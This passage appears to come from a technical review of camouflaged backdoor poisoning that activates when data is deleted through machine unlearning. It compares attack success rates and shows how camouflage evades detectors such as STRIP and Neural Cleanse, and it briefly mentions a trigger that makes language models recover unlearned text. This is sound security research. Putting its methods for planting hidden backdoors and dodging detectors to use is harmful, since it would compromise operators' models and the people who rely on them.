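With cross-entropy, a plain frog image with the trigger already has some of this effect. If the network divides all its confidence between "frog" and "airplane", the gradients of one image under those two labels point in exactly opposite directions, and the generator can't improve on that. The generator can help only when the network assigns some confidence to other classes.

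The margin loss uses a separate model that Zhao and colleagues train on clean data and poison without camouflage. Write $s_y$ for the score this model gives to the camouflage image's true class and $s_{adversarial}$ for the score it gives to the attacker's class. The loss is

$$L_{margin} = \max(0, \; s_{adversarial} - s_y + 5).$$

It reaches zero once the true class leads the attacker's class by 5, which makes the true class about 148 times as probable. So even a network with an active backdoor should classify the camouflage image correctly.

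This may not make better camouflage. The generator could satisfy the margin loss by erasing the trigger from its input image, and the network can't learn anything about triggers from an image without one. The gradient-opposing loss may not prevent this, because it doesn't depend on the gradients' magnitude.

### The ablation and the ratio of camouflage to poison

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500 poison images, 1,500 camouflage images and a request to delete 250 of the latter. The poison is 10% of its class, far less than UBA-Inf used with LC. The victim carried out the deletion with First-Order unlearning, an approximate method that adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the deleted examples. The results with parts of the method removed, averaged over three runs, were:

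| Version | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion | Benign accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 12.67% | 87.87% | 83.24% |
| No camouflage generator | 61.74% | 69.41% | 92.50% |
| No activation loss | 23.48% | 73.76% | 86.98% |
| No gradient-opposing or margin loss | 25.48% | 63.76% | 84.34% |

Without the camouflage generator, the backdoor is already active before deletion, with an ASR of 61.74%. Adding the generator without its two special losses lowers this to 25.48%, and adding the losses lowers it by another 13 points. As with UBA-Inf, most of the suppression doesn't depend on the more elaborate part of the design. The losses matter more after deletion, when they raise the ASR by 24 points. Zhao and colleagues removed both losses at once, so it is unknown whether the margin loss helps.

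They also varied the amount of camouflage:

| Camouflage images per poison image | ASR before deletion | ASR after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.08% | 79.64% |
| 1 | 30.77% | 83.07% |
| 2 | 21.84% | 85.62% |
| 3 | 12.67% | 87.87% |

The middle column is as expected, but the last column is strange. If the request always covered 250 images, it removed the whole camouflage set in the first row and only a sixth of it in the last row. Yet the backdoor was strongest when 1,250 camouflage images remained. It was even stronger than in the version that never had a camouflage generator, so lifting the suppression can't fully explain the result.

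First-Order unlearning probably explains much of this. Raising the loss on a triggered frog labelled "frog" does more than remove the image's influence, because it trains the network not to predict "frog" when the trigger is present. The update also has effects that don't depend on the camouflage. When Zhao and colleagues trained a network with the poison but no camouflage and then deleted 250 random clean images, the ASR rose from 60.72% to 83.64%. When they used the full attack but applied the deletion to the clean originals of the camouflage images, the ASR rose from 12.67% to only 36.78%. The camouflage images themselves therefore matter a great deal, but the effect of removing them is hard to separate from the side effects of the update.

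The update also lowers the model's ordinary accuracy, which fell by ten points in the full attack and by seven when Zhao and colleagues deleted random images from an unpoisoned network.

Exact unlearning has no such side effects, which makes the attack's success with SISA (an ASR of 89.01% after deletion) harder to explain. Judging by the ratio table, a network retrained with 1,250 of the 1,500 camouflage images should have an ASR between 12.67% and 21.84%. Splitting the data into two shards changes the numbers a little, and triggers optimised for SISA may be stronger, but neither seems enough to explain the difference, which Zhao and colleagues don't discuss.

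### How much better than its rivals?

Zhao and colleagues report that their method had the lowest ASR before deletion and the largest rise afterwards in every comparison they ran. But they adapted the rival methods to their clean-label setting themselves, and for UBA-Inf they used the LC backdoor, which had the weakest results on GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet in Huang and colleagues' tests. Even so, the difference on CIFAR-10 with SISA was modest. ASR rose from 14.69% to 89.32% for UBA-Inf and from 8.91% to 89.01% for Zhao and colleagues' method. The gap was much wider with First-Order unlearning.

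Zhao and colleagues' account of earlier work also makes their method look more novel than it is. They say earlier deletion-activated backdoors, including one by Liu, Wang and colleagues, generally rely on false or altered labels. But Liu, Wang and colleagues use clean-label poison, as do two of UBA-Inf's four backdoors. Zhao and colleagues add a way to design clean-label poison and its camouflage together.

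### Backdoors that deletion creates without camouflage

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning*, describe an attack that needs no planted data. The attacker contributes ordinary images and later asks the operator to delete a carefully chosen few. Let $\omega_j$ be 1 if the attacker requests the deletion of image $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau$ be the trigger. The attacker looks for the $\omega_j$ and $\tau$ that minimise

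$$\alpha \sum_k \ell(x_k, y_k; \theta_u) + \beta \sum_k \ell(x_k + \tau, \, y_{adversarial}; \theta_u) + \gamma \sum_j \omega_j,$$

where the images $x_k$ are the attacker's own test set and $\theta_u$ again stands for the parameters after deletion. The first sum keeps ordinary accuracy high, the second makes the trigger work, and the third keeps the request small. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. Since choices between 0 and 1 don't have gradients, the attacker lets each $\omega_j$ vary between them and rounds at the end.

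On CIFAR-10 with a first-order method, an attacker who had supplied 10% of the training data reached an ASR of 72.3%, compared with 1.8% when random images were deleted. An attacker who had supplied half of the training data reached 92.3%, but ordinary accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 85.2% after random deletions. So the attacker avoids planting anything suspicious but must supply a very large amount of data, at least 5,000 images in these tests. The attacker must also know which unlearning algorithm the operator uses.

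This is not camouflaged poisoning, because there is no poison to cancel. Liu, Wang and colleagues' other attack comes closer. The attacker plants a few correctly labelled images with a trigger, too few to create an obvious backdoor, and then has some of their own contributed images deleted to amplify the effect. The poison has little effect before the deletion because there is so little of it, not because the deleted images were designed to suppress it.

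*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes a similar attack called UNCLEAN. The attacker spreads a weak trigger signal over several classes, then requests deletion of clean counterparts of the poisoned images. When Zhao and colleagues ran UNCLEAN on CIFAR-10, its ASR rose from 14.28% to 83.49% with SISA, but only from 22.84% to 41.65% with First-Order unlearning.

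The term "camouflage" is more useful if it covers only examples that the attacker plants to cancel the poison. UBA-Inf and Zhao and colleagues' method both use such examples, as does *BadFU*, in which a malicious participant in federated learning contributes both backdoor and camouflage examples. A broader definition could cover any training example whose presence suppresses an error. That would include UNCLEAN's clean images, but also much of the ordinary data in any poisoned dataset, so the term would no longer identify a particular attack.

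Other attacks from 2025 use deletion for different purposes. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, reverse the order: the backdoor works first, and a later deletion removes both it and the evidence. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes an attack on language models that are supposed to have unlearned certain texts. The attacker puts a trigger into the examples marked for forgetting. The model then passes the usual tests but recovers the forgotten material when a prompt begins with the trigger.

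### Whose records does the attacker delete?

Zhao and colleagues criticise UNCLEAN because the images it deletes need not be ones the attacker submitted. They argue that a realistic request must match records in the training data and must come from the person who supplied them. The attacks differ on this point:

| Attack | What the attacker plants | What the attacker asks to delete | Did the attacker submit it? |
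|---|---|---|---|
| UBA-Inf; Zhao and colleagues | Poison and camouflage | Camouflage | Yes |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, without poison | Nothing altered | Chosen ordinary images | Yes |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, with poison | A little poison | Chosen contributed images | Yes |
| UNCLEAN | Weak poison in several classes | Clean counterparts of the poison | Not necessarily |

A service that records who uploaded each image could reject UNCLEAN's request if the clean images came from someone else. If the images were never in the training data, the service would have nothing to delete. Unless the operator checks the images first, an approximate unlearning method can still do harm in that case, because it computes an update from whatever images it receives.

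The attacker could get round the problem by uploading each image twice, once clean and once with the trigger, and later withdrawing the clean copy. The deletion request would then be valid, though the service might notice the many near-duplicates. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of UNCLEAN that deletes only images from the training data. With SISA, its ASR after deletion was 76.73% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.49% for the original version. On ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes, its ASR was slightly higher than the original's. The restriction is therefore reasonable but does little to stop the attack.

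The 83.49% is itself puzzling. SISA retrains without the deleted records, so a request to delete images it never used should not change the model. Presumably some or all of the clean images were in the training data, in which case the realistic objection to the request is about who owns them.

An operator can check ownership most easily when users upload data through accounts. Liu, Ye and colleagues distinguish people who contribute data from people who request deletion, and note that the same person often does both. An operator who gathers images from the web may have no list of contributors, and would have to accept some other proof that the requester has a right to the image. Checking is even harder in federated learning because the participants keep their data, so in an attack like *BadFU* the operator has no records of its own to compare with the request.

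## How activation depends on the deletion method

A camouflaged attack works best when deletion fully removes the camouflage's influence. Retraining without the camouflage leaves a model trained on clean data and poison, as in ordinary data poisoning. ReVeil's backdoors, for example, returned to almost full strength after exact unlearning. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that an operator who has found only part of the poison can't remove a backdoor by retraining, because the new model learns the trigger again from the rest. In a camouflaged attack, the operator hasn't found any of the poison, so all of it stays in the training data.

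Many operators would instead use an update that takes less compute, and it isn't obvious that this would also activate the attack. There is a mathematical argument that some approximate methods must activate it, but the others have only been tested in experiments.

### The argument for certified methods

Certified removal comes with a guarantee that the updated model is statistically close to a retrained one. Let $M$ be the model the update produces and $R$ the model that retraining on the remaining data would produce. Both are random, because training involves random choices. In the definition that Marchant and colleagues use, the following must hold for every set $T$ of possible models:

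$$P(M \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(R \in T) + \delta \quad \text{and} \quad P(R \in T) \le e^{\epsilon} P(M \in T) + \delta.$$

If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ were both zero, nobody could tell from the model which procedure the operator had used. Larger values allow bigger differences.

Di and colleagues believe that their attack should work against any approximate method with a provable guarantee, although they lacked the resources to test this. The guarantee makes their belief precise:

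1. Let $T$ be the set of models that make the attacker's error. Membership depends only on the model itself and not on how the operator produced it.
2. Retraining without the camouflage produces a model in $T$ with probability $p$.
3. The guarantee covers the attacker's deletion request.
4. By the second inequality, $p \le e^{\epsilon} P(M \in T) + \delta$, so

$$P(M \in T) \ge e^{-\epsilon}(p - \delta).$$

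Suppose retraining activates the attack 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.01. The certified update then activates it at least 71% of the time if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and at least 29% of the time if $\epsilon$ is 1.

The other inequality often gives a better figure. Applied to the models that do *not* make the error, it yields

$$P(M \in T) \ge 1 - \delta - e^{\epsilon}(1 - p),$$

which raises the two minimums to 0.77 and 0.45. The guarantee also sets a maximum, $1 - e^{-\epsilon}(1 - p - \delta)$, by the same kind of reasoning.

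| $\epsilon$ | Minimum, first bound | Minimum, second bound | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.11 | none | 0.97 |

As the certificate gets stricter, the probability of activation gets closer to what it would be after retraining. A loose certificate doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed, but it doesn't protect the operator either.

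Both lower bounds are linear in $p$, so they also hold when $p$ is an average over many targets, as Di and colleagues' success rates are.

### Which systems the argument covers

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. The definition above, as Marchant and colleagues state it, covers the deletion of a single record, but an attacker may want to delete hundreds. An operator could apply a one-record guarantee repeatedly, but the values of $\epsilon$ add up. For 250 records at 0.1 each, the total $\epsilon$ is 25, and the guaranteed probability of activation falls below one in ten billion.

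The removal method they examine avoids this by computing a single update for a whole set of records. The method keeps a running bound on the accumulated error and fully retrains the model when the bound gets too high. The bound rises faster when a deletion moves the parameters further. Camouflage must strongly influence the model to work, so deleting it could well force a full retraining, and the attack would then activate with probability $p$.

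The success rates in the published attacks may also be too high to use for $p$. The certified method adds random noise to the training objective from the start to hide the small errors of its updates, so the relevant $p$ is the success rate of poison on models trained with that noise. Nobody appears to have measured this rate.

The biggest limitation of the certificates that Marchant and colleagues studied in 2022 is that they apply only to linear models with convex, smooth losses. They don't cover even the linear classifier in Di and colleagues' experiments, because its hinge loss is not smooth at one point. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) that most practical deletion methods for deep networks are heuristics with no such guarantee.

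The argument is therefore sound but applies to few of the systems that an attacker would care about.

### Deleting the camouflage in batches

An attacker might prefer several small deletion requests to one large one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with BAU's trigger version by deleting a tenth of the camouflage at a time and retraining from scratch after each request. These are some of the resulting attack success rates (ASR), in per cent:

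| Camouflage deleted | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.84 | 1.90 | 5.09 | 0.45 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 8.58 | 3.08 | 9.83 | 1.91 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 16.83 | 6.56 | 22.07 | 5.24 | 12.7 |
| 80% | 58.91 | 24.84 | 45.50 | 40.17 | 42.4 |
| 90% | 81.25 | 44.47 | 58.87 | 57.87 | 60.6 |
| All | 93.92 | 88.95 | 78.03 | 77.66 | 84.6 |

Deleting the first half of the camouflage raised the ASR by 9.61 percentage points on average, and deleting the second half raised it by another 71.97. The last tenth accounted for 24 of those points. On Fashion-MNIST, that tenth was ten images, compared with 50 poison images, and deleting it doubled the ASR.

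A likely reason is that a classifier outputs only the label with the highest score. As camouflage disappears, the trigger increasingly raises the score of the attacker's label, but the output doesn't change until that score exceeds the true label's. Many triggered images probably switch labels at around the same stage.

The attacker benefits because the early deletion requests have almost no visible effect, and ordinary accuracy varied by less than 0.35 points on each dataset over the whole series. But the attacker must get nearly all of the camouflage images deleted. If the operator lost track of a tenth of them, or refused to delete them, the backdoor would be much weaker on three of the four datasets and somewhat weaker on MNIST.

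### Sharding and slicing

BAU needs more planted images against SISA, which retrains only the models whose shards contained deleted data. Zhang and colleagues divided the data into shards at random and looked for the number of planted images that would keep the attack about equally effective. The counts in the table include both poison and camouflage images.

| Shards | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
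|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 900 | 400 | 87.21% |
| 3 | 600 | 350 | 1,700 | 1,000 | 83.20% |
| 5 | 800 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,600 | 81.29% |
| 7 | 1,100 | 550 | 3,800 | 1,900 | 79.83% |
| 9 | 1,500 | 700 | 4,300 | 2,500 | 78.36% |

The paper's introduction says that sharding can raise the number of planted images an attacker needs "exponentially", but its results section says "almost linearly". The reported numbers support the results section. With nine shards, the attacker needs 4.7 to 7.5 times as many images as with one. If the increase on CIFAR-10 from one shard to three had continued exponentially, nine shards would have required more than 15,000 images.

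A random division gives each shard only a fraction of the planted images, and most of the shards' models need a working backdoor because they decide the final label by majority vote. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each of these models needs about as many poison images as one model trained on all the data, which would explain the near-linear growth. On CIFAR-10 the number was smaller, at about 167 poison images per shard with nine shards, compared with 300 for the single model. That may be because each shard also has less clean data.

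Using nine shards as a defence lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost nine points, but by less than one point on MNIST. The operator also loses SISA's speed advantage when the attacker requests deletion, because hundreds of randomly scattered images will almost certainly include some from every shard.

BAU's other version, which targets a single image with noisy copies under two labels, still went from 0% to 100% success with nine shards. On CIFAR-10, this took 10 poison images and 20 camouflage images, compared with 5 and 10 without sharding.

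SISA can also divide each shard into slices. It adds them to the training data one at a time and saves the parameters before each addition, so a deletion only requires retraining from the last save before the deleted example was added. Going from one slice to nine raised the camouflage needed by an average of 26.7% for the trigger version and 112.5% for the single-image version. The 112.5% increase amounts to perhaps 10 to 20 extra images. The amount of poison stayed the same on three of the four datasets, so slicing offers little protection.

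SISA is normally classified as an exact unlearning method because its models are retrained without the deleted data, though Zhang and colleagues call it approximate. BAU's success against SISA therefore doesn't show that it would work against approximate unlearning.

### Amnesiac Unlearning

Di and colleagues did try one approximate method, Amnesiac Unlearning. During training, the operator records how each batch of images changed the parameters and which images were in it. To delete some images, the operator subtracts the changes from every batch that contained any of them:

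$$\theta_u = \theta_{cpc} - \sum_{b \in B} \Delta\theta_b,$$

where $B$ is the collection of affected batches and $\Delta\theta_b$ is the change from batch $b$. A short period of further training on the remaining data then repairs some of the damage. The records are large, and each CIFAR-10 experiment took about 200 gigabytes of memory.

With 1% camouflage and either 0.5% or 1% poison, poisoning succeeded in two of five runs, and the camouflage worked in both. Di and colleagues conclude that the attack "continues to be effective", which is a generous reading of two successes in five, particularly as ordinary accuracy after deletion was only about 76%, compared with 91.3% for a clean model.

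Some arithmetic suggests why accuracy fell so far. If each batch had 100 images, as in their other CIFAR-10 experiments, and 1% of the training images were camouflage, about 63% of batches would contain at least one camouflage image:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Deleting the camouflage would then undo nearly two thirds of all training steps, including most of what the network had learned from clean images. The further training would have to rebuild much of the network from data that still included the poison. If so, the test is more like a retraining that stopped early than a precise removal of 500 images.

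The network's poor accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the errors. If a network with 76% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly, it would give any particular wrong label to fewer than 3% of images. But real mistakes aren't evenly spread (networks often confuse cats with dogs), and Di and colleagues didn't run a comparison in which they deleted random images instead.

Strangely, the camouflaged models also had low accuracy, between 72% and 77%. These should be the models before deletion, and in the retraining experiments planted data hardly changed accuracy. Di and colleagues don't explain the figures. If the figures are right, an operator would have noticed a serious problem before receiving any deletion request.

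### SISA, PUMA and First-Order unlearning

Zhao and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of deletion methods. They tested their own clean-label attack, which trains separate generators for triggers and camouflage, against SISA with two shards and two approximate methods, First-Order unlearning and PUMA. PUMA estimates how the deleted examples influenced the model and compensates by reweighting the remaining data. They tested UBA-Inf and other attacks in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the results for the two main attacks were:

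| Attack | Deletion method | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generators | SISA | 8.91% | 89.01% | 91.39% | 90.82% |
| Two generators | PUMA | 13.74% | 86.99% | 93.38% | 80.77% |
| Two generators | First-Order | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35% | 83.24% |
| UBA-Inf | SISA | 14.69% | 89.32% | 92.24% | 91.04% |
| UBA-Inf | PUMA | 17.36% | 84.16% | 90.39% | 82.94% |
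| UBA-Inf | First-Order | 17.36% | 54.09% | 90.39% | 84.59% |

UBA-Inf had identical figures before deletion in the PUMA and First-Order tests, so both tests probably started from the same trained networks. After deletion, its ASR was 30 points higher with PUMA than with First-Order. The operator's choice of update therefore determines whether a UBA-Inf backdoor works on most triggered inputs or on about half.

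The other attacks in the comparison show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, all of them were strongest under SISA, the exact method. Sleeper Agent with added noise camouflage reached 99.40% with SISA, 67.63% with PUMA and 62.46% with First-Order unlearning. The original version of UNCLEAN reached 83.49%, 47.43% and 41.65%. On ImageNet-10, First-Order unlearning again activated all of them less than SISA did, though PUMA and SISA were sometimes about equal.

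Zhao and colleagues' own attack barely depends on the deletion method, probably because the attacker simulates a deletion while designing the planted images and can fit them to the operator's algorithm. When the simulated algorithm differed from the one the operator used, activation was generally weaker but still effective in most cases.

The two approximate methods, PUMA and First-Order unlearning, approximated retraining poorly in these tests. Deleting 250 of 50,000 images should hardly affect ordinary accuracy, and with SISA, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 1.2 points. PUMA lowered the two-generator network's accuracy by 12.6 points, and First-Order unlearning lowered it by 10.1. On ImageNet-10, where the request covered 150 images, PUMA lowered accuracy by 13.5 points for the two-generator attack and 14.5 for UBA-Inf. An operator who checked the updated model's accuracy would have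 good reason to reject the model before the attacker could use the backdoor.

This general damage doesn't create the backdoor by itself. When Zhao and colleagues used First-Order unlearning to delete random clean images from an unpoisoned network, the ASR rose only from 3.93% to 7.29%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that activation comes mainly from removing the camouflage's influence, because applying the update to the clean originals of the same images raised the attack success rate much less. But First-Order unlearning can also overshoot and train the network to give wrong answers on triggered images. Separating the two effects would require retraining the network without the same 250 images, and they ran these controls only with First-Order unlearning.

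### A sixth of the camouflage

SISA should provide that comparison, but its ASR of 89.01% after retraining doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' test of different camouflage ratios. Deleting 250 of the 1,500 camouflage images leaves 2.5 for each poison image, and based on that test, the ASR at this ratio should be at most about 22%.

BAU is a different attack, but its results make the 80-point jump after deleting a sixth of the camouflage look even odder. Deleting a fifth of BAU's camouflage under full retraining raised the ASR by less than three points on average.

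The division into two shards can't explain it. Even if all 250 deleted images were in the same shard, that shard would still have about 500 camouflage images and 250 poison images, a ratio of 2, and the other shard would be unchanged.

Triggers fitted to SISA may be stronger than those in the ratio test, which used First-Order unlearning, but they would have to be much stronger to reach an ASR of 89.01%. In the First-Order experiments, a network trained with the poison and no camouflage had an ASR of only 60.72%, so even deleting all 1,500 camouflage images probably wouldn't produce an ASR of 89.01% with those triggers.

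The results for Sleeper Agent suggest a different explanation. Zhao and colleagues tested it with the same number of camouflage images and the same size of deletion request, and its ASR under SISA still rose by more than 60 points, although its triggers and noise camouflage were not fitted to any deletion method. If two such different attacks both activate almost fully after losing a sixth of their camouflage, the cause may be how the SISA experiment was run. For instance, retraining may have left out more camouflage than the stated 250 images. This is speculation, and Zhao and colleagues offer no explanation.

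The finding that a small deletion request is enough to activate the attack looks credible for First-Order unlearning, where the update can overshoot, but doubtful for exact deletion. Retraining a single, unsharded network on the clean data, the poison and the remaining 1,250 camouflage images would settle the question.

### Could incomplete deletion keep the attack dormant?

An approximate method can also remove too little, so camouflage that the operator has supposedly deleted might still suppress the error.

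Pawelczyk and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote *Hidden Poison*, tested how well eight approximate methods remove poison. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1.5% poison, gave each method the complete list of poisoned images and allowed it up to a tenth of the original training computation. One of their attacks was gradient matching, the basis of Di and colleagues' camouflage. None of the methods matched retraining. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted examples, reduced the effect of targeted poison on ResNet-18 but didn't bring a similar improvement on GPT-2, a small language model.

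Results depended heavily on the type of poison. Continued training on the remaining data worked fairly well against poison meant to lower overall accuracy. With 750 such images, accuracy rose from 81.67% to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% that retraining achieved. The same method usually failed against targeted poison. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, also reports that how well the methods undo poisoning varies greatly with the attack and its settings. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), which first tested the first-order update that Zhao and colleagues adopted, found that none of the methods it compared, including that update, could completely undo the effect of flipped labels.

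All these experiments delete poison. Whether the same methods would also leave *camouflage* working is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt that it carries over. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two explanations for their results:

- Poison moves the parameters much further than the same number of random clean images would, so undoing it takes more steps than a cheap update allows.
- It moves them in a direction that is nearly at right angles to the gradients of clean images, so further training on clean images doesn't push them back.

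Experiments on simple linear models support both explanations. The first probably also applies to optimised camouflage, since the attacker designs it to have a large effect with few images. The second is less likely to apply, because deleting camouflage leaves the poison in the training data, whereas deleting poison leaves only clean data. Further training on the remaining poison pushes the model towards the attacker's error.

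That push may be weak at first. A fully trained network already fits most of its training images, including the poison, so the gradients from those images are small. If the operator stops after a few passes through the data, the camouflage may still work. Running Pawelczyk and colleagues' eight methods on camouflaged networks would be a straightforward test, but no published study seems to have done this. Methods that only continue training will probably activate the attack slowly, and methods that push against the deleted images will probably activate it faster, as First-Order unlearning did.

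An operator may not be able to tell whether a deletion was complete. A common check is a membership inference attack, which uses the model's loss on an example to guess whether the example was in the training data. Most of the eight methods seemed to work well by this check. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test, in which they added a known pattern of random noise to some training images, deleted those images, and measured whether the model's gradients on the clean originals still correlated with the noise. They found that all eight methods left traces of the deleted images.

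Incomplete deletion would still be a bad defence. It also leaves honest users' data in the model, which defeats the purpose of unlearning, and it may only postpone the attack. Once the operator has removed the camouflage from the stored training data, the next full retraining, even a routine one, will use the poison without the camouflage.

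## Why checks made before deletion miss the attack

Properly deleting the camouflage activates the attack, so the best time to stop it is before deploying the model. At that stage the operator can examine the trained model and its training data. Checks on the model test for bad behaviour, which the camouflage suppresses. Checks on the data search for bad examples, which are present throughout the dormant phase because the attack needs them. A data check therefore fails only if the planted examples look too much like ordinary ones.

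Researchers have tested model checks far more thoroughly than data checks, and nearly all of the tests involve backdoors. These model checks look for a rule that misclassifies many inputs. Targeted poisoning causes an error on a single unaltered target, which doesn't involve such a rule, so these checks would probably miss it even without camouflage.

### How three detectors work

Alam and colleagues tested ReVeil against STRIP, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix.

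STRIP blends one input with many clean images and records the network's answers. When the input is an ordinary frog, blending it with a ship, a dog and a truck gives varied and uncertain answers. When the input has the trigger of an active backdoor, the network keeps answering "airplane" whatever the other image shows. STRIP measures the uncertainty as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. The entropy is 0 if the network is certain of one class, and about 3.3 if it divides its confidence evenly among ten. Unusually low entropy across the blends is the sign of a backdoor. In the dormant phase the trigger no longer fixes the answer, so a triggered frog has about the same entropy as any other frog.

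Neural Cleanse doesn't need any triggered inputs. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to images of other classes. Turning frogs into airplanes normally takes a large patch, but an active backdoor provides a shortcut, and the attacker's label then needs a much smaller patch than the others. If $s$ is the patch size for one label, its anomaly index is

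$$\frac{|s - \text{median}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where the median is taken over all labels and MAD is the median distance from it. (The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation.) Neural Cleanse flags a network when an unusually small patch has an index of 2 or more.

Camouflage only has to weaken the shortcut enough that the attacker's label no longer stands out from the others. Suppose nine labels need patches of 85, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 115 pixels, and "airplane" needs only 20. The median is 99, the MAD is 7.5, and the index for "airplane" is 7.1. If camouflage raises the patch for "airplane" to 80 pixels, it is still the smallest of the ten, but the index falls to 1.7.

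Beatrix uses the network's internal activations to measure how strongly pairs of features occur together for an input, then compares the result with the usual pattern for the class the network assigns. When an active backdoor causes the network to classify a frog image containing the trigger as "airplane", the image's internal features differ from those of real airplanes. That mismatch mostly disappears if the network correctly classifies the image as "frog".

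### ReVeil's scores

Alam and colleagues ran all three detectors with increasing amounts of camouflage. The table shows the detectors' scores for the BadNets checkerboard, first with one camouflage image per poison image and then at the higher ratio in brackets.

| Dataset | STRIP (detected if positive) | Neural Cleanse (detected from 2) | Beatrix (detected from 7.38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.024, then −0.017 (3) | 2.12, then 1.77 (3) | 31.76, then 7.01 (4) |
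| GTSRB | 0.023, then −0.023 (3) | 2.63, then 1.19 (4) | 9.37, then 5.75 (4) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.016, then −0.034 (2) | 2.14, then 1.88 (2) | 15.77, then 5.43 (4) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.021, then −0.019 (3) | 2.29, then 1.92 (3) | 18.97, then 6.06 (4) |

With equal numbers of camouflage and poison images, every detector flags the network on every dataset, so an attacker who uses this little camouflage will probably be caught. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix gave the clearest signal, scoring more than four times its threshold.

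Some of the passing scores are close to the detector's threshold. Beatrix's score of 7.01 on CIFAR-10 is only 5% below its threshold, and two of the Neural Cleanse scores are above 1.85. The attacker can widen the margin by adding more camouflage, and Alam and colleagues report that five camouflage images per poison image were enough to get all four triggers past all three detectors.

Lowering the thresholds would help the operator only if clean networks score well below them, and Alam and colleagues don't report scores for unpoisoned networks. For Neural Cleanse, some false alarms are likely even at the usual threshold. If the patch sizes for a clean network followed a bell curve, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of an index of 2 or more on the small side. With ten labels, about one clean network in five would have at least one such label:

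$$1 - 0.977^{10} \approx 0.21.$$

The score of 2.12 on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, even though the backdoor worked on 63.40% of triggered images at that ratio. Lowering the threshold to 1.75 would catch the network that scored 1.77, but by the same calculation it would also flag about a third of clean networks.

STRIP also needs inputs that contain the trigger. A researcher testing a known attack can make as many as necessary, but an operator would have no known examples before deployment, because the attacker hasn't sent any to the model and the operator doesn't know which training images contain the trigger.

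### Neural Cleanse and channel shuffling against BAU

Zhang and colleagues tested the trigger version of BAU in its dormant phase with Neural Cleanse and Randomized Channel Shuffling. The second method relies on the idea that a network uses only a few filters to detect a trigger but many to represent the features of ordinary images. It shuffles the filters in the last few convolutional layers and measures how much the output of the last of these layers changes. The pattern of changes should differ in a network with a backdoor.

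Zhang and colleagues covered 36 settings, combining four datasets with nine ways of dividing the training data into shards and slices. The average Neural Cleanse index for the attacker's label was 1.062, and the highest was 1.866, which is below 2.

The test of channel shuffling used 25 dormant and 25 benign networks trained in each setting. It measured the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.469, which the paper describes as worse than guessing.

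However, an AUROC far below 0.5 means that the detector separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. With 25 networks in each group, chance alone would usually give a value between about 0.34 and 0.66. The lowest value was 0.227, on CIFAR-10 with nine slices, and reversing the detector's ranking there would give 0.773.

Something other than the backdoor may explain this difference. Zhang and colleagues trained each benign network on a random 90% of the clean data, but trained the dormant networks in that setting slice by slice. On CIFAR-10, all four values below 0.38 came from networks trained in slices, so the method may have detected the different training procedure. To find out, they would need to test benign networks trained in slices too.

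### Would the detectors find the backdoor when it is active?

A low score doesn't prove that camouflage hid the backdoor, because the detector might also miss the same backdoor in its active state.

A detector that misses a camouflaged backdoor might also have missed it without the camouflage. This is unlikely for ReVeil's BadNets results, because all three detectors flagged the network when there was less camouflage. It is more plausible for some other triggers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that Neural Cleanse works well against patches but can miss triggers spread over the whole image, such as blended patterns and warping. ReVeil's WaNet trigger is a warp, so Neural Cleanse might have missed it even without camouflage.

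Zhang and colleagues expect existing detectors to work on BAU once deletion has activated it, but they don't report scores for the activated networks. Neural Cleanse would plausibly find a small square in the corner, but their experiment doesn't show how much of the low score is due to dormancy.

Zhao and colleagues tested STRIP against their clean-label attack before and after deletion, and it failed both times. Before deletion, the entropies of clean and triggered inputs overlapped substantially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. After deletion, they still overlapped on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet-10 the triggered inputs had higher entropy than the clean ones, whereas STRIP relies on them having lower entropy. STRIP probably fails because blending images disrupts the faint, image-specific trigger. Since this trigger evades STRIP even after deletion, the result doesn't show that dormancy helped.

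Because entropy rose on ImageNet-10, a detector that flagged unusually high as well as unusually low entropy might catch some triggered inputs after activation, though Zhao and colleagues didn't try this.

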